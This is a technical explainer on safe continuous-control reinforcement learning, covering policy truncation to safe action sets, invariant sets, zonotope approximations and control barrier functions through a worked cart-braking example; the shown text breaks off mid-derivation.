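# Truncating stochastic policies to a safe action set in continuous-control reinforcement learning

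## What a hard limit on actions means for a learned controller

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. In continuous control, an action is a real number or a list of them, such as a motor torque or an acceleration. The controller usually draws each action at random from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and a neural network computes the mean and spread from the current sensor readings. This randomness lets the controller explore, but it also gives every range of actions, including dangerous ones, some chance of being executed. Truncation sets the probability to zero outside a set of permitted actions and scales up the probability inside it.

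Suppose a cart on a straight track must reach a wall quickly without hitting it. Once a second, the controller picks an acceleration between −2 and 2 m/s², the limits of the motor. The cart is 2.5 m from the wall and rolling towards it at 1 m/s. If it accelerates at 1 m/s² for the next second, it will travel 1.5 m and reach 2 m/s. It will then be 1 m from the wall, which is exactly the distance it needs to stop under full braking. Any higher acceleration ends in a collision, whatever the controller does afterwards. The safe action set in this state is therefore the interval from −2 to 1 m/s². This set changes from state to state, and computing it requires a model of the cart and its brakes.

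Suppose training produces a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The limit is then one standard deviation above the mean, and about 16% of draws exceed it. More training usually reduces the standard deviation. At 0.25, the share falls to 2.3%, which still gives a 90% chance of at least one unsafe draw in 100 such decisions. At 0.125, it is about three draws in 100,000. The share never reaches zero because a Gaussian extends infinitely in both directions. Training may also move the mean toward the limit. If the reward favours arriving early, the best accelerations are just below the unsafe ones, and once the mean reaches the limit, half of all draws are unsafe regardless of the standard deviation.

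Always executing the mean after training does not guarantee that the controller stays within the limit. The mean is the output of a network, and nothing keeps it below 1 m/s² in a state unlike those met in training. On a physical cart, the exploratory actions would also have driven the cart into the wall long before training finished. In the graduate lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) writes that a stochastic policy "supplies exploration, not a safety certificate".

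### How a policy learns from its own actions

The state $s$ is what the controller observes, here the distance to the wall and the speed. The policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability density of action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights. Each step yields a reward $r(s,a)$. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over a run, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between zero and one and makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts $\theta$ to maximize the expected return $J(\theta)$.

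An action is worth repeating if it does better than the policy's average action in the same state. That difference in expected return is the advantage, $A(s,a)$. The policy-gradient formula turns it into a direction for changing the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

The average is over the states and actions that the policy itself produces, with earlier steps weighted more heavily under discounting. The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the score, the direction of weight change that makes action $a$ more likely. For the mean $\mu$ of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the score is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$. If the action drawn from the curve above is 0.9 m/s², the score is $0.4/0.25=1.6$, so a positive advantage raises the mean and a negative one lowers it. The formula requires no derivative of the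 reward or of the cart's physics, but it does require the log-probability under the distribution that actually generated the action. Lee lists checking that the log-probability matches this distribution among the routine diagnostics for a training run that goes wrong.

The entropy $\mathcal H=-\mathbb E[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)]$ measures how random the policy is in a given state. For a Gaussian, it grows with the logarithm of the standard deviation. Many training methods add an entropy bonus to keep the distribution from narrowing before the controller has explored enough. For the cart, this bonus counteracts the narrowing that made unsafe draws rarer.

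Proximal policy optimization (PPO) collects a batch of actions, updates the policy several times on that batch, then discards it. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that produced the data, so PPO weights each advantage $A$ by the ratio $\rho=\pi_\theta(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, maximises the average of $\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A\big)$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a common setting, making a good action more than 20% likelier than it was under the old policy does not increase the objective further. Clipping removes the incentive for larger changes but does not prevent them, and it does not take into account whether an action is dangerous.

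Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores past experience in a buffer and learns from it repeatedly, which helps when time on the robot is limited. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) trains the policy to maximise the discounted sum of $r+\alpha\mathcal H$, where the temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight on the entropy $\mathcal H$. A second network, the critic, estimates how good each action is. SAC improves the policy by differentiating through the sampled action. It writes the action as $a=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, so a small change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ shifts the action by a known amount. The log-probability enters SAC's objective through the entropy, whereas it enters PPO's through the ratio.

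### Hard limits and average limits

Under a hard constraint, the action $a_t$ that the controller executes must lie in the safe action set of $s_t$ at every step $t$ of every run. Engineers often start from a condition on states. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, write it as $h(s_t)\le 0$ for all $t\ge 0$, where $h$ is positive in states that violate the condition, for instance when the cart is inside the wall. This becomes a condition on actions if the controller may use only actions after which it is still possible to avoid every violation. If the dynamics are deterministic and known exactly, a policy that gives no probability to any other action never leaves the region where safety is achievable.

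Most research on safe reinforcement learning solves a different problem, the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost signal $c$ to the reward and maximises expected return subject to

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

The expectation is taken over whole trajectories, so a safe run can offset an unsafe one. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, note that work on Safety Gymnasium, a standard suite of test tasks, typically sets the budget $d$ at 25. A policy can meet an average of 25 with half its runs at zero and the other half at 50. A limit on the average suits battery use or wear, where the total matters, but it is the wrong specification for collisions. Li and colleagues stress that single trajectories can break the limit even when the policy is optimal for the stated problem.

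Setting the budget to zero closes this gap in theory. Because costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. Wagner and colleagues build their method on this equivalence, but they assume that training happens in simulation or somewhere else where collisions do no harm, because their policies only approach zero cost as training proceeds. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) tightens the problem differently, by limiting the cost of each step separately, so a low cost at one step cannot offset an excess at another. These limits still apply to mean costs, and the learner may exceed them while exploring.

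The simplest approach subtracts a penalty from the reward when something goes wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a collision penalty of 100 to show why this doesn't guarantee safety. A 1% risk of collision reduces the expected reward by one unit, so if driving faster gains more than one unit, taking the risk still increases the expected reward. Wagner and colleagues report that larger penalty weights, however, often produce overcautious policies that fail at the task. In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) attribute the problem to the learning signal. Whether an action is permissible is fixed, but the penalty mixes this fact into a noisy reward, and the learner has to recover it by repetition.

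The one large advantage of soft methods is that they need no model of the system, because the controller learns what is dangerous from experience. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey and benchmark, recommends them for settings where an unsafe action does no major damage. A hard guarantee that also holds during training requires a model whose predictions cover everything the real system can do, because without one the safe action set cannot be determined.

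### From masked choices to a truncated density

For years, controllers that choose from a finite list of actions have been able to enforce such sets by action masking, which gives invalid actions zero probability. It is the usual method in strategy games, where most commands are invalid at any given moment. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through a case with four actions. The network outputs a number for each action, its logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Equal logits give each action a probability of 0.25. If the third action is invalid, the program replaces its logit with a huge negative number before the softmax, and the other three probabilities rise to 0.33. If the first action is then drawn, the mask changes the score with respect to the four logits from (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25)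 to (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). Huang and Ontañón prove that the gradient computed with the mask is the true policy gradient of the masked policy.

They then trained PPO agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game, on maps from 4×4 to 24×24 squares. On the largest map, a randomly chosen unit is valid about 0.3% of the time. Masked agents reached the full return of 40 on every map. Agents that instead received a penalty for invalid commands did well only on the smallest map, and their average return never rose above 1 on the others. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, offer an explanation for such failures. Training without a mask lowers an action's probability in states where it is invalid, and because all states share the same network weights, the probability also falls in states the agent has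 not reached yet. For example, an agent in a dungeon game can rarely use "descend the stairs" but needs it on a staircase. For a softmax policy with shared features, they prove that the probability of such an action can shrink exponentially before the agent first needs it.

The trained network hardly learns the limit itself, so a controller that relies on masking has to keep the mask for as long as it runs. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, returns on the two largest maps fell from 40 to about 17 and the agent issued invalid commands again.

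For continuous actions there is no list of logits to overwrite. Most methods let the policy propose anything and then move an unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, as *X-Safe* (2026), a paper on robot arms, observes. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, carried masking over directly. They take the base policy, meaning the density that the network outputs, set it to zero outside the safe action set, and divide by whatever probability is left so that the total is one again:

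$$\pi^{\text{safe}}_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\mathbf 1[a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)]}{Z_\theta(s)},\qquad Z_\theta(s)=\int_{\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\pi_\theta(\tilde a\mid s)\,d\tilde a.$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals one for a permitted action and zero otherwise. The normalising constant $Z$ is the base policy's probability of choosing a permitted action. For the cart with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, $Z$ is 0.84, so the density at every permitted acceleration rises by a factor of 1.19 and the density at 1.2 m/s² drops to zero.

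A program that uses this formula must sample actions from the truncated density and compute their log-probability for the update, and it can get either one wrong independently of the other. If every executed action comes from the safe set, the constraint holds even if the training code has errors. The log-probability for the update is now $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\log Z_\theta(s)$. $Z$ depends on the weights (moving the cart's mean from 0.5 to 1 lowers it from 0.84 to 0.5), but the second term is easy to overlook because $Z$ looks like a constant. Code that omits this term still keeps the cart safe, but its gradient is wrong because it uses the log-probability of the untruncated policy.

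Huang and Ontañón had already tested this mistake for discrete actions. They called it naive masking, which means sampling from the masked probabilities but updating with the unmasked ones. In their four-action example, every action earns the same reward, so the correct masked update averages to zero. The naive update averages to 0.08 for each valid logit and −0.25 for the invalid one, so it steadily shifts the policy even though there is nothing to learn. In the game, the naive agents did surprisingly well, with returns that matched or beat those of the correctly masked agents on all but the largest map, where they came close (38.5 against 40). But their policy changed far more from one update to the next, and on the largest map they needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, against 18% for the correctly masked agents.

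With continuous actions the damage can be much worse. In *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) trained PPO and SAC on two navigation tasks and a simulated quadrotor. They always sampled from the truncated density and varied only the log-probability and entropy used in the update. When they used the base policy's log-probability and entropy, training failed or stalled in almost every combination. The exception was PPO on the quadrotor with polytope safe sets (regions with flat faces), where the uncorrected version finished slightly ahead of the approximate corrections. The 2024 paper also doesn't fit the general result well. It treated $Z$ as a constant because it lacked a tractable gradient, yet it reported higher final rewards than PPO without a mask on its four tasks. The difference may be partly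 due to how much probability the truncation removes. The missing term is small as long as $Z$ stays close to one across the weights reached during training. It grows when the safe set is narrow or when the policy's mean is pushed against the set's edge, as it is by the cart's reward.

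## Computing the set of safe actions

Truncation takes the safe action set as given, so any mistake in that set carries over to the controller. For a system with inertia, it is not enough to rule out the actions that cause a collision in the next step, because the remaining actions may leave the system moving too fast to avoid a later collision.

Suppose the cart has a weaker motor than before, with accelerations between −1 and 1 m/s². It is 0.875 m from the wall and rolling towards it at 1 m/s. If it holds acceleration $a$ for one second, its distance $d$ and speed $v$ become

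$$d'=d-v-\tfrac{a}{2}=-0.125-\tfrac{a}{2},\qquad v'=v+a=1+a.$$

The cart avoids a collision during this second if $a$ is below −0.25. At $a=-0.3$, it ends the second 2.5 cm from the wall, moving at 0.7 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 24.5 cm under full braking, so $a=-0.3$ passes the test but makes a crash certain.

Kim's (2026) critical review of safety claims in robotics, *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, tested such a rule on a simulated robot with inertia moving between ten obstacles. The controller ruled out only those accelerations that would cause an overlap two time steps (0.02 s) ahead, and the robot collided in 87–93% of trials, depending on its speed limit. In a similar test, a robot model that sets its velocity directly never collided, because it can stop at once. Kim warns that demonstrations on such models are weak evidence about robots with inertia.

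As in the earlier example, the next state must leave the cart able to stop. Braking at 1 m/s² from speed $v'$ takes $v'^2/2$ metres, so the requirement is $d'\ge v'^2/2$, or

$$-0.125-\tfrac{a}{2}\ \ge\ \tfrac{(1+a)^2}{2}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a^2+3a+1.25\le 0.$$

The roots are −2.5 and −0.5, but the motor cannot go below −1, so the safe action set is $[-1,-0.5]$. At −0.5, the cart is moving at 0.5 m/s after one second and is 0.125 m from the wall, exactly the distance it needs to stop.

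The same algebra gives the upper limit in other states as $\tfrac12\big(\sqrt{1+8d-4v}-2v-1\big)$, capped at 1, as long as $d\ge v/2$. If the wall is closer than that, the cart has to stop and reverse before the second is over, and the limit becomes $-v^2/(2d)$. A program that checks only the cart's position at the end of each step would miss this case. For example, a cart 0.1 m from the wall at 0.5 m/s needs 0.125 m to stop. If the wall is ignored, full braking stops the cart and returns it to its starting point by the end of the second, but the cart would hit the wall after 0.28 s.

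### Reachable sets and invariant sets

For a general system, let $\mathcal A$ be the actions the actuators can produce, $\mathcal S$ the states that satisfy the safety condition, and $\mathcal W$ the disturbances that may act on the system, such as gusts or errors in the model. The reachable set $\mathcal R_{\Delta t}(s,a)$ contains every state in which the system could end a step that starts in state $s$ with action $a$, under any disturbance in $\mathcal W$. The set $\mathcal R_{[0,\Delta t]}(s,a)$ also includes the states the system could pass through on the way. For many kinds of system, these sets cannot be computed exactly, so programs compute larger sets that contain them. A safety check that uses the larger sets may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one.

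A subset $\mathcal C$ of $\mathcal S$ is a robust control invariant set if, for every state $s$ in $\mathcal C$, there is an action $a$ in $\mathcal A$ with

$$\mathcal R_{\Delta t}(s,a)\subseteq\mathcal C\quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal R_{[0,\Delta t]}(s,a)\subseteq\mathcal S.$$

The safe action set $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ consists of all actions that meet these two conditions. For the cart, $\mathcal S$ contains the states with $d\ge0$. The invariant set $\mathcal C$ contains the states in $\mathcal S$ where the cart is rolling towards the wall and $d\ge v^2/2$. It also contains every state in $\mathcal S$ where the cart is stationary or rolling away from the wall, provided that the track behind it is clear.

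Safety at all later times follows by induction. If the system starts in $\mathcal C$, its safe action set contains at least one action. Executing any action in this set keeps the system in $\mathcal S$ during the step and leaves it in $\mathcal C$ at the end, whatever the disturbance, so the same argument applies to the next step. The result holds however the controller chooses within the set, even if it draws at random from an untrained network. Krasowski and colleagues prove a version for any test that accepts an action only if every possible next state is safe and has an accepted action of its own.

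A disturbance affects the cart's limit in two ways. If the true acceleration can differ from the chosen one by up to 0.1 m/s², the brakes deliver only 0.9 m/s² in the worst case, which shrinks $\mathcal C$ to $d\ge v^2/1.8$. The disturbance also acts during the current step, so $a+0.1$ replaces $a$ in the equations for $d'$ and $v'$. Solving again gives a safe set of about $[-1,-0.613]$. Lowering the old limit by 0.1 would give −0.6, which is slightly too high because it doesn't account for the weaker brakes in later steps.

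Any invariant set is enough for the induction, but a larger one permits more actions. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (Rungger and Tabuada, 2016) considers the largest invariant set inside $\mathcal S$. Every controller that always satisfies the constraints chooses its actions from the safe action sets that this largest set defines.

### Finding an invariant set

The cart's invariant set follows directly from its braking distance, but for most systems a program must search for the set. The classical algorithm starts with all of $\mathcal S$ and repeatedly removes the states from which no action leads back into the remaining set. If the program checks the cart only at the end of each step, the first round removes the states with $d<v-0.5$ and the second those with $d<2v-2$. These lines touch the curve $d=v^2/2$ from below, so the remaining set is too large until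 the algorithm has finished. For example, a cart moving at 2 m/s, 1.6 m from the wall, stays in the set after the first round because full braking leaves it 0.1 m short of the wall after one second, but it is then still moving at 1 m/s and will crash. Rungger and Tabuada point out that the intermediate sets are generally not invariant, so stopping the algorithm early gives no safe controller.

Working backwards from states that are certainly safe avoids this problem. A cart at rest in front of the wall can stay there. The first round adds the carts that can come to rest within a second, which have speeds up to 1 m/s and $d\ge v/2$. The second round raises the maximum speed to 2 m/s and adds the condition $d\ge 1.5v-1$. These lines join points on the curve and lie above it in between, so the set misses some safe states but is invariant after every round. This variant works for linear systems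 without disturbances. For disturbed systems, Rungger and Tabuada modify the first algorithm so that every step must land inside the previous set with a fixed margin. Once a round moves the boundary by no more than that margin, the result is invariant. The amount of computation can grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

Restricting the shape of the sets makes larger systems manageable. A zonotope is a centrally symmetric polytope, which a program stores as a centre $c$ and a matrix $G$ whose columns are its generators:

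$$\langle c,G\rangle=\{\,c+G\beta \;:\; |\beta_i|\le 1 \text{ for every } i\,\}.$$

*Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* (Mitchell, Budzis and Bolyachevets, 2019) uses a linear program to choose the size of a zonotope. *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano, 2024) uses a generalisation called constrained zonotopes to compute an inner approximation of the set of states from which a linear system can be steered safely. For a 100-dimensional system and 20 steps, this takes under 15 seconds on a standard computer.

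Safe actions are harder to compute for nonlinear systems. The general method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, instead fix a linear backup controller and compute a set that is invariant under it. Because this set may be much smaller than the truly safe region, they also let the learned policy act wherever the backup controller can return the system to the set within a given number of steps. Their guarantee is statistical. Krasowski and colleagues describe a version with a hard guarantee, in which the program checks a complete braking manoeuvre that ends in a set already known to be safe.

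A network can also learn the boundary from experience. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) trained one to do this for a car braking in front of an obstacle. (They call a state "safe" if it satisfies the limit now and "feasible" if the policy will go on satisfying the limit from there.) The learned boundary followed the true stopping boundary over most of the state space but deviated in states that training had rarely visited. Such a boundary may be accurate enough to guide learning, but it cannot support the induction, which fails if any state in the set has no safe action.

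### A polytope of actions for linear dynamics

The cart's dynamics are linear, as are those of many systems close to an operating point:

$$s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t+w_t,\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12\\1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{for } s=\begin{pmatrix}d\\v\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $\mathcal C$ has flat faces, the safe action set does too. The derivation uses the support function $\rho_{\mathcal C}(\ell)=\max_{x\in\mathcal C}\ell^\top x$, which measures how far a set extends in the direction $\ell$. For the next state to stay behind the face with outward normal $\ell$, $\ell^\top s_{t+1}$ must not exceed $\rho_{\mathcal C}(\ell)$. The worst disturbance adds $\rho_{\mathcal W}(\ell)$ to the left-hand side. Moving everything that doesn't depend on the action to the right gives

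$$(\ell^\top B)\,a\ \le\ \rho_{\mathcal C}(\ell)-\rho_{\mathcal W}(\ell)-\ell^\top A s.$$

This gives one linear inequality in $a$ for each face of $\mathcal C$. Together with the actuator limits, these inequalities define a polytope of safe actions. Only the last term depends on the current state, so the program can compute everything else in advance.

The two-step set from above has the faces $d\ge0$, $d\ge v/2$ and $d\ge1.5v-1$. For the second face, $\ell=(-1,\tfrac12)$ and $\rho_{\mathcal C}(\ell)=0$. In the running example $As=(-0.125,1)$, so $\ell^\top As=0.625$, and $\ell^\top B=1$. Without a disturbance, the inequality is $a\le-0.625$. The other two faces give weaker limits of −0.25 and −0.3125. With the disturbance of 0.1 m/s², $\rho_{\mathcal W}(\ell)=0.1$ and the limit falls to −0.725. The weaker brakes also move the third face to $d\ge1.5v-0.9$ and lower the top speed to 1.8 m/s,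 but neither change affects this state.

The support function of a zonotope with centre $c$ and generators $g_i$ is $\ell^\top c+\sum_i|\ell^\top g_i|$, because the maximum is reached when each $\beta_i$ has the sign that makes its term positive. In the appendix to their paper on truncated distributions, Stolz and colleagues use this formula to build the polytope for a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. Their printed recipe takes the generators of $\mathcal C$ and $\mathcal W$ as the directions $\ell$, which is not enough in general. For example, take a parallelogram centred at the origin with generators $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The point $(2,-1)$ lies outside it, because reaching the point would take $\beta_1=3$, yet it passes the tests in both generator directions. A test along the face normal $(1,-1)$ rejects the point, since its value there is 3 and the parallelogram extends only to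 1. A program that copies the recipe can therefore accept actions that leave the invariant set. It should instead use the normals of all the faces, in both directions. There can be many of these, since a zonotope with 12 generators in six dimensions has up to 1,584 faces.

Obstacles need a further approximation, because the space around an obstacle is not convex. For an agent that moves by $a$ in each step, Stolz and colleagues draw the tangent plane to each round obstacle at the point nearest the agent and forbid moves beyond it. If the agent is at the origin and an obstacle of radius 1 is centred at $(1.5,0)$, the rule limits the horizontal move to 0.5. This excludes the move $(0.9,1)$, although the straight path to that point clears the obstacle by 0.11. With this rule, the safe action set is a polytope. The agent also avoids the obstacle between steps, because a straight line between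 two points on the same side of a plane stays on that side.

### The largest zonotope of actions

Some methods need the safe actions in the form of a zonotope. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz and colleagues fix a template matrix $\tilde G$ of generator directions and let an optimiser choose the centre $c$ and a positive length $p_i$ for each generator:

$$\max_{c,\,p}\ \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{P}p_i\Big)^{1/P}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal Z\subseteq\mathcal A,\quad \mathcal R_{\Delta t}(s,\mathcal Z)\subseteq\mathcal C,\qquad \mathcal Z=\langle c,\ \tilde G\,\mathrm{diag}(p)\rangle.$$

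Adding two zonotopes means adding their centres and concatenating their generators. If $\mathcal W$ has centre $c_{\mathcal W}$ and generators $G_{\mathcal W}$, the reachable set of all the actions together therefore has centre $As+Bc+c_{\mathcal W}$ and generators $[\,B\tilde G\,\mathrm{diag}(p),\ G_{\mathcal W}]$. $\mathcal W$ also includes the linearisation error and the trajectory's curvature within a step, so the program needs no separate constraint for the times between steps.

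To check that one zonotope lies inside another, the program doesn't have to list any faces. The zonotope $\langle c_1,G_1\rangle$ is inside $\langle c_2,G_2\rangle$ if there are a matrix $\Gamma$ and a vector $\beta$ with

$$G_1=G_2\Gamma,\qquad c_2-c_1=G_2\beta,$$

and if the absolute values in each row of $[\Gamma\ \beta]$ add up to at most one. Under these conditions, any point $c_1+G_1\lambda$ of the first zonotope equals $c_2+G_2(\Gamma\lambda-\beta)$, and every coefficient $\Gamma\lambda-\beta$ is between −1 and 1. The test may fail for a zonotope that does fit, but it never passes one that doesn't.

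All the constraints are linear in the unknowns. The objective is the geometric mean of the lengths, which replaces the zonotope's volume because the volume is slow to compute. The result is an exponential cone program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers solve efficiently. Its solution is the largest zonotope only by this measure and only among those with the chosen generator directions.

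The choice of directions matters most when the components of the action are coupled. The 2D quadrotor is a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has two thrusts, each between 6.83 and 8.59. Their sum lifts the drone and their difference turns it. Suppose that in some state the drone must not turn sharply, so the thrusts may differ by at most 0.1. The safe actions then form a narrow strip along the diagonal of the square of possible thrusts. A box contains every combination of thrusts within its two ranges, so the highest value of one thrust must be within 0.1 of the lowest value of the other. The largest box that fits has an area of 0.01, while the strip has an area of 0.34. A zonotope with a generator along $(1,1)$ can stretch the full length of the strip. Stolz and colleagues use a template with the directions $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(1,0)$ for this drone.

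When they allowed only boxes, the solver often found the problem infeasible. They attribute this to the poor fit between boxes and the true set, but that can't be the whole reason, because any set with an interior contains some tiny box. The solver may have been unable to handle sets that thin. Their later paper did train controllers with box-shaped sets on the same drone, so boxes can work there. For their 3D quadrotor, whose four actions affect separate parts of the motion, the template is the identity matrix, which produces a box.

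### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function yields safe actions without an explicit reachable set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard introduction. The method starts with a function $h$ that is at least zero in the states the system may occupy (the opposite sign to the constraint $h$ in the previous section). The dynamics must have the form $\dot s=f(s)+g(s)a$, which is linear in the action. The controller may then use only actions that satisfy

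$$\nabla h(s)^\top f(s)+\nabla h(s)^\top g(s)\,a\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(s),\qquad \alpha>0.$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which $h$ changes. On the boundary, where $h=0$, $h$ must not fall. Further inside, $h$ may fall, but the maximum allowed rate shrinks as the boundary gets closer. For a given state, everything except $a$ is a known number or vector, so the inequality describes a half-space of actions.

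For the cart, $h=d-v^2/2$ is the distance that would remain after full braking. Its rate of change is $-v-va$, so the condition becomes $a\le-1+\alpha h/v$. In the running example, $h=0.375$, and the upper limit on $a$ is −0.81 for $\alpha=0.5$ and −0.625 for $\alpha=1$. A larger $\alpha$ lets the cart approach faster and brake later.

Kim calls a function that merely describes the desired region a candidate. It becomes a valid barrier function only with a proof that, in every state of the claimed region, some action within the real actuator limits satisfies the inequality. The cart's function is valid because full braking makes the left-hand side zero. If an engineer assumed brakes twice as strong and used $h=d-v^2/4$, the condition on the boundary would be $a\le-2$, which the motor cannot deliver. The plain distance $h=d$ fails because its rate of change, $-v$, doesn't contain the acceleration,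 so the inequality doesn't restrict the action.

The usual theorem also assumes that the controller reacts continuously and that its action varies smoothly with the state. A truncated policy draws a new random action at each step and holds it until the next. With $\alpha=2$, the cart's condition permits accelerations up to −0.25. This is safe if the controller corrects itself continuously, but holding −0.25 for a full second brings the cart to the wall at 0.75 m/s. A sampled controller therefore needs a condition on the whole step, such as $h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\kappa)\,h(s_t)$ for every possible disturbance, with $\kappa$ between zero and one. It also needs a separate check of the path between the two states. With $\kappa=1$, the condition requires only that $h(s_{t+1})\ge0$, which gives the cart's limit of −0.5 again. Such a condition is linear in the action only if $h$ and the dynamics are.

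In Kim's obstacle course, barrier conditions suited to a robot with inertia led to no collisions with gains of 2 or less, but to collisions in 50–82% of trials with gains of 5. Kim notes that the collisions prove the high gains invalid, but that their absence doesn't prove the low gains valid. Conditions that are each valid can also conflict. When a robot had to avoid 20 moving obstacles at once, a filter built from barrier conditions reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 19.4% to 10.8%. One likely cause of the remaining collisions is that the half-spaces for different obstacles had no reachable action in common.

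Other work can supply some of the missing proofs. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to systems whose dynamics deviate from the model. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) constructs barrier functions from sets already known to be invariant, including scaled zonotopes.

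### Empty sets and lost performance

Inside an invariant set, the exact safe action set is never empty. If a program finds an empty one, the system may have left $\mathcal C$, for example because a gust was stronger than the model allows, or $\mathcal C$ may never have been invariant. In both cases there may be no safe action, and the controller can only do what seems least harmful, usually full braking. Alternatively, safe actions may exist but the approximation missed them, as with the boxes for the quadrotor. The proof of invariance then still provides one safe action per state, which the program can store in advance or a backup controller can compute, and executing it preserves the guarantee.

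Truncation fails when only one safe action remains, slightly before the set becomes empty. If the cart is 0.5 m from the wall at 1 m/s, its only safe action is −1. A Gaussian gives any single value a probability of zero, so the normalising constant $Z$ is zero and the truncated density doesn't exist. The controller has to execute the remaining action directly. It should start doing so while the set still has some width, because dividing by a tiny $Z$ causes numerical errors.

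Approximating the safe action set from inside reduces performance, especially when the reward pushes the controller towards the limit. The table lists the highest acceleration each method allows the cart in the running example, and the resulting distance and speed after one second without disturbances.

| Safe set | Highest acceleration (m/s²) | Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
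| Exact | −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Exact, with disturbance | −0.613 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Polytope | −0.625 | 0.19 | 0.375 |
| Polytope, with disturbance | −0.725 | 0.24 | 0.275 |
| Barrier function, α = 0.5 | −0.81 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Using the polytope rules out slightly more actions here than allowing for the disturbance does. The loss from the disturbance is unavoidable if the disturbance is real, but adding faces to the polytope would bring it closer to the curve and rule out fewer actions. Each added face is one more inequality to check at every step.

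For nonlinear systems, making the set larger or faster to compute may mean giving up the guarantee. Jaitly and Farzan (2026), in *Trusted Polytopic Action Sets for Fast Planning in Underactuated Systems*, build polytopes of short manoeuvres around a planned path. They sample manoeuvres, check where the linear model becomes inaccurate, and cut those parts away. Their planner needs only tens of milliseconds in cluttered planar scenes. But a bad manoeuvre that falls between the samples can remain in the set, which they describe as approximate and not certified.

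Computing the safe set also slows training, because every step needs a new one. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, training with the method that added the least work beyond computing the set took 2.5 hours instead of 1.0 on the 2D quadrotor, 1.5 hours instead of 0.5 on the 3D quadrotor, and 42 minutes instead of under three on a simple navigation task. The safe sets covered on average 28%, 25% and 70% of the available actions in these tasks, respectively.

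## Truncating a Gaussian policy to an interval

When the action is a single number and the safe action set is an interval, every quantity that training needs from the truncated policy has an exact formula. The cart from the previous section is 0.875 m from the wall at 1 m/s, and its safe accelerations run from −1 to −0.5 m/s². Suppose the network outputs a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 in this state early in training. About 84% of its draws would be above the upper limit and another 2% below the lower limit, which is the most the motor can deliver, so truncation removes most of the distribution.

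### Density, mean and entropy

Let the base policy have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the safe interval run from $l$ to $u$. The formulas are simplest when the limits are measured in standard deviations from the mean:

$$l'=\frac{l-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad u'=\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

For the cart, these are −2 and −1. Let $\varphi(x)=e^{-x^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ be the density of a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $\Phi(x)$ be its cumulative probability, meaning the chance of a draw below $x$. The normalising constant is then a difference of two cumulative probabilities:

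$$Z=\Phi(u')-\Phi(l'),\qquad \pi^{\text{safe}}(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{\sigma Z}\,\varphi\Big(\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}\Big)\quad\text{for } l\le a\le u.$$

The cart has $Z=0.1587-0.0228=0.136$, so truncation multiplies the density of every permitted acceleration by 7.4. The log-probability is the base policy's minus $\log Z$:

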